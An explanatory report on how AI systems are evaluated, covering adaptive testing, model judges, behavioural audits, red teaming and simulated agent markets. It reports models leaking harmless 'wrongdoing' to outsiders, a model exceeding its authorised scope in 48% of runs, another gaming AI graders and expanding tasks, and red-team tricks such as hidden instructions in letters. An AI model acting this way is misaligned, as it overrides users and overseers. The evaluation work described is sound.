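Adaptive tests come from education, where they rely on item response theory, a statistical model of how people answer test questions. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so a model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a larger a, the chance rises more steeply around that point, and the question separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. Evaluators estimate a and b from the answers of earlier models.

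We learn most from a question when its result is hard to predict. The usual measure of how much we learn is Fisher information, which for this formula is a²P(1 − P). *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that, in the simpler case where all questions share the same a, information peaks when P is 0.5 and approaches zero as the outcome becomes certain.

Suppose the current estimate of the refund assistant's ability is θ = 0.5 and four questions remain.

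| Remaining question | a | b | P(correct) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim on day 29 of 30 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| A vague complaint that may be a refund request | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| A half-used return ticket after a cancellation | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| A group booking across three airlines | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The program picks the question about the half-used ticket. The assistant has exactly a 50% chance of getting the vague complaint right, but strong and weak assistants perform too similarly on it. If the estimate of θ has a standard error of 0.8, a right answer about the ticket raises the estimate to about 0.9 and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.2. Either way, the standard error falls to about 0.69, compared with 0.76 after the vague complaint. The program then recalculates the information in each remaining question and continues until the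 standard error is small enough.

According to *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), this rule always chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. If the airline wants to measure two abilities, such as knowledge of the rules and arithmetic, the calculation has to track how uncertainty about one relates to uncertainty about the other. The most informative questions also change as a model improves. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that they shift drastically during training in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

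The percentage of correct answers is not a good way to compare assistants in such a test. Because the program looks for questions near each assistant's limit, a strong assistant and a weak one may both get about half of them right. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an evolving AI agent, warns that the raw pass rate on the selected questions may not be close to the rate on the full benchmark. The airline should therefore compare estimates of θ.

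It could also choose one short, informative set of questions in advance and give it to every model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) predicts that this will be less accurate for some models, because a fixed set will contain questions that are too easy or too hard for them. Its procedure discards questions on which earlier models hardly differed. That makes sense for ranking models, but the resulting set would be dangerous as the hospital's only test. If every earlier version warned patients on blood thinners about bleeding, a question that checks for the warning doesn't help rank them, but the hospital still urgently needs to know if the next version omits it. Checks of essential requirements therefore belong in every run, even when the answers are predictable.

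### Keeping scores comparable

If the refund assistant scores 90% in January and 84% on new questions in June, either the assistant got worse or the questions got harder. Test designers distinguish the two with anchor items, which are questions that appear in both tests.

The scale in item response theory has no natural zero. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted chances unchanged, so two separately calibrated tests can have different starting points. Suppose 30 anchor questions have an average difficulty of 0.4 on January's scale and −0.1 on June's. The questions haven't changed, so June's numbers must be 0.5 too low relative to January's. The airline adds 0.5 to each June ability, and an assistant that scored 0.6 in June gets 1.1 on January's scale. If the two scales also differ in spread, the airline has to rescale one to match the other.

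Anchors stop working if they leak. If the assistant has memorised them, it will do unusually well on them, and the airline will overestimate both the assistant's improvement and the difficulty of the new questions. The airline may be able to spot a leaked anchor because it has become much easier while the others have kept their relative difficulty, but not if they all leak together. The airline also has to retire any anchor whose correct answer changes with the fare rules. Unlike a school examiner, it can check the result by giving June's questions to January's assistant, provided the vendor still offers that version.

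### The rapid saturation of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games. A model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses from a handful of actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning before it can win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed without having seen them before.

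Models score higher when they learn with fewer actions. On each level, evaluators divide a human player's number of actions by the model's and square the result, with a cap for models that use fewer actions than the human. If the human needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, because a model can sometimes pass the first one by chance.

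In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model in *ARC-AGI-3*, at 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup in November and 70.3% on the standard one.

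Interactive tests therefore saturate too. This one did within about six months on the adapted setup. Its private games, unfamiliar rules and human baseline made it hard to memorise, but the games still had fixed mechanics and definite goals. ARC Prize acknowledges that they are not as complex and open-ended as the real world. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

The gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from the harness, the software around the model. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. The model scored 96.7% on the adapted harness with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

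The choice of setup can change which model scores higher. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard setup. In ARC Prize's main results table, GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.72%.

A harness can also contain the solution to a particular test. One that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0.0% on a third. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, therefore rules out harnesses made for it but accepts general settings available to every customer. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but the airline will build its own software around whichever model it rents, so it has to test the two together.

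### Simulated passengers and model judges

A simulated user is a language model playing a role, such as a passenger who missed a connection, wants cash and has lost the booking number. Unlike a written script, the simulated passenger can answer unexpected questions, so the airline can see whether its assistant asks for the booking number, contradicts itself or gives in after repeated demands.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that a fixed test set, unlike people and other software, does not react when a system improves. They call for test environments in which the other parties adapt. The airline could do this in a small way by letting simulated passengers remember which excuses worked in earlier conversations.

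Simulated people can be easier to help than real ones, as they were in the Oxford study of medical advice. A likely reason is that a model playing a patient describes its symptoms more completely than a real patient does. The airline therefore shouldn't assume that success with simulated passengers predicts success with real ones. It can still use the simulations to find conversations that go wrong, and it can make the simulated passengers more realistic by comparing them with real transcripts, for example on how often passengers leave out details or give up.

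Developers often use another model to mark these thousands of conversations. An early test of this approach, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chat answers was better in more than 80% of cases, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that model judges could favour longer answers or whichever answer came first. However, comparing chat answers differs from detecting rare misconduct, and a judge that agrees with people on most conversations can still seriously misestimate how often misconduct occurs.

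Suppose the refund assistant misleads passengers in 100 of 10,000 conversations. A judge catches 90 of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest ones, or 198. It agrees with a perfect human reviewer 97.9% of the time, yet it reports 288 misleading conversations, nearly three times the true number. If the airline knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

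To learn those rates, people have to label a random sample that includes conversations the judge passed. If they check only the flagged ones, they will find the false alarms but none of the misses.

The error rates may also change when the assistant changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the danger is real for an airline that uses a model judge to choose between assistants. People should mark a new sample after every major update.

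### Automated behavioural audits

An automated behavioural audit combines simulated users, simulated tools and a model judge. A person might write a short brief for testing whether the hospital's discharge assistant conceals its own mistakes when the ward is busy. An auditor model turns the brief into a scenario and plays both the doctor and the medical record. The doctor mentions that twelve beds must be free by noon, and the record returns a laboratory result that contradicts a draft the assistant has already sent. The auditor responds to each of the assistant's actions over many turns and may go back to an earlier point to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception or giving in to pressure, and people read the most worrying cases.

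Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, released in October 2025, works this way. Anthropic's first tests with it found behaviour that capability tests would have missed. Models sometimes tried to report an organisation's "wrongdoing" to outsiders even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

A model shows that it has an ability by succeeding in a sound test. A tendency is how often the model does something when it could do otherwise, so measuring it requires many runs under carefully varied circumstances. An airline could test its assistant with 200 conversations in which a passenger politely requests a refund on day 31, a day after the deadline, and another 200 in which the passenger insists that a member of staff has already promised one. If the assistant wrongly refunds 2 of the polite passengers and 30 of the insistent ones, it can apply the rule but breaks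 it more often under pressure. A list of refund questions might miss this, because the assistant could answer them all correctly.

In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) propose supplementing benchmark rankings with a profile of such tendencies. They want to test what a model does when a user is confident but wrong, or when an earlier statement conflicts with a later instruction. They also point out that a model may use cautious language and still be badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A profile would help the hospital, which might prefer a slightly less knowledgeable assistant that admits when a record is unclear.

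One OpenAI evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorised scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A difference that large is unlikely to be noise in any reasonably sized test, but GPT-6 Astra's true rate could still be above zero. After 100 runs without a failure, for instance, it could be about 3%. The models might also behave differently if they recognise the scenario as a test.

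Good conduct in one scenario doesn't establish how a model will behave in others, or how its successor will behave. Mowshowitz describes the later GPT-6.2 Astra as prone to expanding its tasks beyond what the user asked for, and reports mostly negative reactions from users. These reactions come from people who chose to comment, so they can't be used to estimate a rate to compare with OpenAI's 0%, but they can suggest scenarios for the next audit.

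Audits of two versions of the assistant are also hard to compare. The auditor reacts to what the assistant says, so the conversations will differ even when the brief is the same. Running each brief many times reduces the effect of chance. If the hospital switches to a more capable auditor model, it should also use that model to retest the old assistant. Otherwise, it may blame the new assistant for failures that the old auditor could not have provoked.

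### Red teams

Human testers can change their whole line of attack, including its target. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to the Prussian army's war games of the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces represented the enemy. In the United States, it became a way of challenging military plans, and later of simulating attacks on computer systems. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have narrowed it to finding flaws in finished models, and that a red team could do more good by questioning a project before anyone builds it.

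Sociotechnical red teaming restores some of that breadth. The team tries to break the way people work with the model as well as the model itself, and it includes people who know the work or would be harmed by failures. For the discharge assistant, a security engineer might hide an instruction in a referral letter to see whether the assistant follows it. A pharmacist might test it on two medicines with similar names, and a night nurse might approve a draft during a shift change. A Spanish-speaking patient who reads little English might use the printed instructions and read "once" as the Spanish word for eleven.

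Majumdar and colleagues report that most company employees who do this work have limited expertise in languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is still only in English. They recommend mixed teams in which technical staff look for model vulnerabilities, policy experts for regulatory conflicts and domain specialists for effects on real work. This recommendation follows sensibly from experience in cybersecurity, but it comes without a measure of how much each team member adds.

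*STAR* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, matched raters judging attacks to the demographic group that a conversation concerned, and found that they were more sensitive to harm than other raters. This is some evidence for including affected people when deciding what counts as a failure, but it leaves open whether they also find different failures. The hospital could investigate that by giving a team of engineers and a mixed team the same number of hours, then comparing the failures they found.

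The overlap between the two teams' lists would also give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 30 distinct faults, the other finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60. Together the teams found 40, so about 20 remain. The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Obvious faults tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

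Even a complete list of faults would not show how often they occur in use. Red teamers choose attempts they expect to work, and they try variations once they find a weakness. If 50 of 500 attempts succeed, the 10% success rate reflects the testers' skill and persistence as much as the assistant's safety. A more experienced team might reach 30% against the same assistant.

To estimate how often the assistant will fail, the airline needs to know how often passengers create the conditions for a failure and how often the assistant fails under those conditions. Suppose red teamers discover that a forged email from a manager gets the refund assistant to approve a false claim 60% of the time. If one passenger in 10,000 tries it, the airline will pay about 6 false claims per 100,000 conversations. If the trick spreads online and one passenger in 100 tries it, the number rises to about 600, although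 the assistant hasn't changed.

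## Testing when people and markets respond to the system

Passengers have little reason to try the forged-email trick before the airline releases its assistant, so last year's conversations contain hardly any such attempts. The airline could sample those conversations fairly and score every answer correctly but still misjudge next year's losses, because releasing the assistant changes the messages passengers send.

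### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank considers a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome.

Standard machine-learning theory assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), where θ stands for the deployed model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from making decisions with it. The performative risk is the model's average loss, or error, on the data it helps to create:

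PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case and ℓ is the loss. A test on past data draws Z from the distribution that existed before release, so even a perfect result doesn't show that the performative risk is low.

Suppose the airline uses a model to predict next month's refund claims, in thousands, and hires staff to match. More staff means faster refunds, which encourage more passengers to claim. Claims then average 10 + εθ, where θ is the prediction and ε is the strength of the response. Before the airline used the model, claims averaged 10, so a model that predicts 10 shows no bias on past data. But if ε is 0.5, acting on that prediction raises average claims to 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15, so the prediction is 5 too low.

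The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, then do the same again the following month.

| Month | Prediction (ε = 0.5) | Claims | Prediction (ε = 1.2) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |

With ε = 0.5, the error halves every month and the predictions approach 20, which is correct because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable when retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model. With ε = 1.2, each retraining multiplies the error by 1.2 until the airline runs out of passengers.

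In the general case, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is the least the loss curves as the model changes (strong convexity), and β is the fastest the slope of the loss can change with the model or the data (smoothness). For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1, as in the example. They also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. The loss used to train a large language model isn't convex, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the refund assistant itself.

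A stable model may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues imagine a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads for tosses that come up heads 75% of the time. The model with the lowest performative risk forecasts 83% for tosses that come up heads 77% of the time. Its forecasts are biased, but they make heads more likely and the coin easier to predict, which cuts the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. An organisation that judges models only by their error could therefore favour models that make people more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a worse example, in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

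*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) showed that retraining on data from several earlier rounds, rather than only the latest, reaches stability in a broader class of problems. This can help when people react against a prediction. If passengers avoid the days that the airline describes as busy, so that ε is −1.2, its predictions swing ever wider when it retrains on the latest data, but settle when it averages the last two rounds. They don't settle with the same averaging when ε is +1.2. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, also describes methods that try to protect underrepresented groups while the model settles.

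The airline has to run an experiment to estimate ε, because its past records contain no responses to the model. If it acts on a prediction of 10 in some regions and 14 in comparable ones, and claims average 15 and 17 respectively, then ε is about (17 − 15) ÷ (14 − 10) = 0.5.

### The train-test-deploy gap

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same data each time it is deployed, but real passengers learn over time and watch one another. Trivedi and colleagues therefore extend the idea to sequences of decisions with several strategic parties. They use "endogenous non-stationarity" for changes that deploying a system causes in its surroundings or in the measure of its success. A summer rush doesn't count, because people would fly in August with or without the assistant.

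The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting difference in performance:

gap = performance on historical data − performance after others have responded

Trivedi and colleagues identify three ways others respond to a system. People change their behaviour, as when writers accept a phone's suggested phrases and so produce more uniform text for the next system to learn from. Institutions change their rules, as universities did after plagiarism detectors arrived. Other algorithms also adapt. Smart appliances on an electricity grid can all switch on when the price falls and off when it rises, which makes demand less steady.

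They also argue that a system undermines itself when it exploits old patterns too aggressively. Suppose the airline's assistant learns to approve any hotel claim with a receipt and refuse the rest. In a test on last year's claims, this rule would have saved £100,000. If people respond by forging receipts, and the forgeries cost the airline £140,000, the rule loses £40,000 overall.

Trivedi and colleagues sketch a proof for only this part of the argument. They assume that other parties respond in their own best interests, that these responses vary smoothly with the system's policy, that the old pattern would still bring gains if nobody responded, and that the responses hurt whoever deployed the system. If the responses are strong enough, improving the system on historical data makes it worse in use. The proof follows from the chain rule of calculus, and its assumptions already include much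 of the conclusion. Passengers can also adapt in helpful ways, such as by learning to put the booking number in their first message.

Trivedi and colleagues argue for the broader claim that a more capable system couldn't simply predict everybody's responses, but they don't prove it. They point out that people also react to forecasts, and that there are too many combinations of people, institutions and algorithms to model. They support this with the record of forecasting in financial markets and epidemics. This is a good argument against relying on prediction alone, but the retraining theorem makes it weaker when responses are mild, because a system can then catch up by retraining, without predicting them.

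The paper's remaining examples are illustrative. Its opening story, in which AI booking agents fill San Francisco's restaurants with phantom reservations in 2027, is imaginary. The cases in its appendix involve real systems and real adaptation, but lack the before-and-after performance figures needed to measure a gap.

### Tests in which the other side adapts

Trivedi and colleagues describe an evaluation as a test distribution plus a scoring rule. The evaluation is static if the distribution stays the same whatever the system's policy, and dynamic if the distribution depends on the policy because other parties adapt to it. This definition of dynamic is stricter than the usual one. Writing new refund questions every month wouldn't qualify unless the assistant's earlier behaviour affected the questions. Adding studies of users and social effects wouldn't qualify either if those studies treated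 the surroundings as fixed.

Trivedi and colleagues set four conditions for a valid dynamic evaluation. The other parties have to adapt strategically, so simulated passengers should pursue refunds instead of varying their messages at random. Passengers may also anticipate an assistant that anticipates them, and the evaluator has to decide where to cut off this regress. The evaluator must also specify the equilibrium, or settled pattern of behaviour, that the score applies to. Finally, scores must be comparable across runs, systems and populations. Trivedi and colleagues know of no approach that meets all four conditions, but they list five kinds of method to build on.

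| Method | How the airline might use it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with many actors | Simulated passengers, claims firms and rival airlines revise their tactics over many rounds | Real ones may respond differently |
| Repeated sessions with people | The same volunteers return every few weeks | Real adaptation may take longer or involve other people |
| Adaptive red teaming | Attackers learn from each refusal | The airline may attract different attackers |
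| Signals that react to the system, such as prediction markets | People bet on the assistant's error rate, knowing that the odds affect its settings | Bettors may have different incentives from passengers |
| Reweighted records | Analysts estimate from old conversations how a new version would have done | The passengers were responding to the old version |

The equilibrium condition is the hardest to apply because a real market may never settle. Trivedi and colleagues call equilibrium a moving target. The airline could instead report the assistant's performance after one, five and 20 rounds of adaptation, which would at least show whether it is getting better or worse.

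### Markets made of AI agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which language models represent both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent looked for one to three items, such as particular Mexican dishes, and one or two extras, such as parking. It could search, question the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured consumer welfare, which is the value to customers of orders that met every requirement, minus what customers paid.

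When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible welfare. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse when they had more results to choose from. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from three to 100 cut welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

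The agents also chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that being first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as being third, although GPT-4.1 favoured the first contractor by a factor of only 4.5. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food. The experiment tests how agents interact, but it doesn't show restaurants discovering this or the market adapting, because its agents didn't learn from one transaction to the next. The models are more than a year old, so the percentages may no longer hold.

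Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled without further instructions in four parallel markets. Two markets used only Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. One all-Opus market was real, and its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

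For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which is substantial when the median price was $12. The price also depended on the other party's model. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers, so testing one agent alone couldn't show what its owner would receive.

Participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A satisfaction survey would therefore have missed the disadvantage, which Anthropic found only by running the market several times with different agents. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the experiment provides little evidence about sellers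 who set out to exploit a weak agent.

Simulated markets can also give opposite results, so a regulator's view of the risks of AI pricing could depend on the simulator. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes AI sellers that undercut each other until their prices fell below their costs. It also cites Vending-Bench Arena, another simulated market, in which models formed what amounted to price cartels.

### Checking a simulated market

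One way to check a simulation is to repeat an experiment whose result with people is known. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) did this with an experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade an unnamed good, and each knows only the most they can pay or the least they can accept. Economic theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00. Smith's human traders moved towards that price within five rounds.

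Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models. The table shows the spread of prices around $2.00, as a percentage of that price, and the share of possible gains from trade that traders achieved.

| Traders | Spread, round 1 | Spread, round 5 | Gains achieved, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8% | 3.5% | No figure |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
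| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |

No model matched the people, though the smallest came closest. Struski and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test the effect of size, but the result is a reason not to assume that a better model makes a more realistic passenger. GPT-5.4 traders often improved their offers by one cent at a time until the round's 300 turns ran out, so a longer round might have produced more trades. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which also uses the design of an earlier human experiment, agents often kept trading when they would have earned more by staying out.

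A simulation's set-up can create an effect that researchers then credit to a policy, even when nobody expects the agents to imitate people. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) audited their own simulated hotel market, which tested two rules for AI sellers, one against asking about a buyer's budget and one against forcing optional extras into the basic price. In their first version, the rules seemed to raise total welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units with three sizes of the model Qwen2.5. However, buyers could pick individual extras when the rules applied, but had to accept or reject a whole bundle when the rules didn't apply. When Zhu and Chang used the same format with and without the rules, the effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8.

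Some of the remaining gains may have been luck. The four largest gains with the biggest model averaged 229 units. When Zhu and Chang reran those cases three times, the average fell to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. The sellers also may not have been pursuing profit consistently. In a small check, telling them to push harder for profit reduced it from 57.5 to 33.8.

Zhu and Chang then replaced the AI sellers with simple programs whose behaviour they knew. With a program that always maximised profit, the rules lowered total welfare by 24.5 units. With one that forced wasteful extras on buyers, the rules raised total welfare by 18.7 units. Buyers gained 44.0 units in both cases, so measuring only their gains would not have revealed the difference. The second result also confirmed that the simulation could detect a benefit. Zhu and Chang conclude that their study can't show whether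 the rules work, and researchers who simulate other markets could be equally cautious.

### A testbed with real and simulated parts

In 2024, US systems engineers Szajnfarber and Verma proposed a national testbed that would combine real people with simulation. Their paper, *The need for a socio-technical systems testbed to support characterization and evaluation*, responded to a NIST request for ideas. Federal agencies could use the testbed to try out AI systems before buying them and to train operators. It would have to be representative, reproducing the important behaviour of the full system on a smaller scale, and researchers would need to be able to collect data from it.

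Szajnfarber and Verma model their approach on earthquake engineering. Shaking a whole building is rarely practical, and even a detailed simulation can miss important effects because buildings respond to vibration in highly non-linear ways. Engineers therefore use a "hybrid simulation", in which they apply the load to one real joint while a computer simulates the rest of the building and feeds its movements back to the joint. Szajnfarber and Verma also compare choosing a testbed with how biologists choose theirs, using guidelines on which questions they can study in cells, in rats and in clinical trials.

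The airline could have real call-centre staff use the real assistant to handle disputes while a computer simulates thousands of passengers. The simulated queue would grow whenever the staff slowed down, so this would be a good test of whether staff stop checking the assistant under pressure. It would reveal little about whether passengers learn to cheat, because the passengers are simulated.

The analogy is weaker for society than for buildings. Engineers have well-tested equations for steel beams, but the airline has none for how passengers share tricks, and passengers can change their behaviour after reading about the test. Szajnfarber and Verma acknowledge the gap. They ask, for example, how large a network of users must be to reproduce the behaviour of billions of people on social media, and they propose research on representativeness alongside several prototypes. They also present their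 own research centres as well placed to do the work. The proposal is sensible, but it offers no results from such a testbed.

### How much of the real system to reproduce

Suppose ten passengers discover and try the forged-email trick, and each attempt leads, on average, to 0.5 further attempts by friends. The total number of attempts will approach 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 20. If each attempt instead leads to 1.2 more, the number keeps growing until the airline steps in. The arithmetic is the same as in the retraining example.

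Now suppose the airline first tries the assistant on a random 1% of its passengers. A friend who hears about the trick has only a 1% chance of reaching the assistant, so each attempt leads to 0.012 more instead of 1.2. The original ten attempts lead to a total of about 10.1, and the pilot looks safe. Although its passengers, messages and money are real, the pilot prevents most of the spread between passengers that makes the trick dangerous. Giving the assistant to everyone in one small country would be a better test, even with fewer passengers, because people who talk to each other would mostly have access to it.

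A test therefore has to reproduce the ways the system's output can change its later input, over the period that matters for the decision. The control diagram from a hazard analysis is a good place to look for them. Much else can be left out, so the airline doesn't need real aircraft to find out whether passengers share tricks. Some systems have few such feedback routes. A tumour looks the same whether or not software is used to detect it, so past mammograms are a fair test of the software's readings, though not of what radiologists will do after years of relying on them.

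It is harder to know whether a test has included enough. The airline can double the number of simulated passengers, give them longer to learn or use a different model to play them. If any of these changes would reverse its decision, the airline needs real evidence about whatever it changed. Even if none would, the simulated passengers may all share the same mistake. Matching a known human result is stronger evidence. Struski and colleagues tried to do this with a 1962 experiment, but there is no comparable experiment on how people treat a refund assistant.

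The most direct check is to make the simulation forecast something before it happens. Before releasing the assistant in Portugal, the airline could record how many forged claims the simulation predicts for the first and third months, then compare those predictions with the numbers it receives. If the forecast is badly wrong, the airline shouldn't use the simulation to plan a release in ten more countries. If the forecast is right, the airline has some reason to trust a three-month forecast for Spain, but much less reason to trust a three-year one, because claims firms may have built their own agents by then.

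## Combining model tests, red teaming and field tests: two government pilots

Before a full release, the airline might have scores from scripted questions, a list of tricks from its red team and complaints from passengers in a small trial. If the three disagree, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each. NIST tried to combine these kinds of evidence in its ARIA 0.1 pilot (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which put every application through the same three levels of testing. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot instead paired organisations that use AI with specialist testers.

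### Harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones

Five organisations submitted seven applications to ARIA 0.1 (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each application was a chatbot built for one of three tasks. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without revealing anything that happens after a certain episode. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet and preferences, and in Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice.

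Each task was a proxy for a more serious risk. Plot twists stood in for information that a chatbot should protect, such as private data or details of dangerous biological materials. Meal planning stood in for systems that work worse for some groups of people, and travel planning for falsehoods stated with confidence. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST won't run evaluations with information that identifies real people, but it can test whether a chatbot withholds facts about fictional characters. The proxy removes the dangerous content while preserving the ways people try to get information out of a chatbot. NIST can also reuse such tasks for years.

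The rules penalize unnecessary refusals as well as prohibited answers. For example, a chatbot breaks the TV rule if it reveals what happens in a later episode or refuses to discuss an earlier one, so an application cannot earn a good score by refusing everything.

It is less certain that results carry over from the proxy to the real risk. AI companies build safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons, but few have reason to stop a chatbot from revealing how a sitcom ends. A chatbot that leaks a plot twist may therefore still refuse to give dangerous instructions. A chatbot that protects the plot may also still leak trade secrets, because somebody trying to steal them will probably persist longer than a volunteer asking about a television series.

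The meal-planning proxy has a more obvious gap, because the plan describes the risk being tested as worse performance for some groups or in languages other than English, yet NIST planned to run every scenario in English. NIST could check a proxy by giving several applications both the harmless task and, in a secure laboratory, the dangerous one. The proxy is useful if applications that fail one task tend to fail the other.

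### Three ways of testing one chatbot

Model testing used fixed prompts. The travel script included a question about how to get from Gaithersburg, Maryland, to Baltimore's Inner Harbor by public transport, followed by one about how the answer would change for a friend in a wheelchair. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting them to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers chose their own series, meal or trip, and chatted until they felt they had what they needed.

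Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues from these sessions, producing 1,582 annotations. They judged, among other things, whether the application had done what its developers claimed, whether its information was out of date and whether it had broken a rule. Field testers filled in a questionnaire about how helpful, accurate and complete the answers were. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Because people made all these judgements, the pilot avoided the errors of model judges but needed far more labour.

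### How NIST computes the index

The results go into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes its structure as a measurement tree, in which each number summarises the numbers on the branches below it. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk. The pilot measured "validity and reliability" risk, roughly the risk that an application doesn't do what its intended use requires.

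The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the answers to each question into an item score.
2. Combine the item scores into one score from annotators and one from users. This is the mean, except that field testers' scores use the median.
3. Average the annotator and user scores to get a score for the testing level. Model testing has only annotators, because an engineer typically ran the script.
4. Take the highest of the three level scores as the headline.

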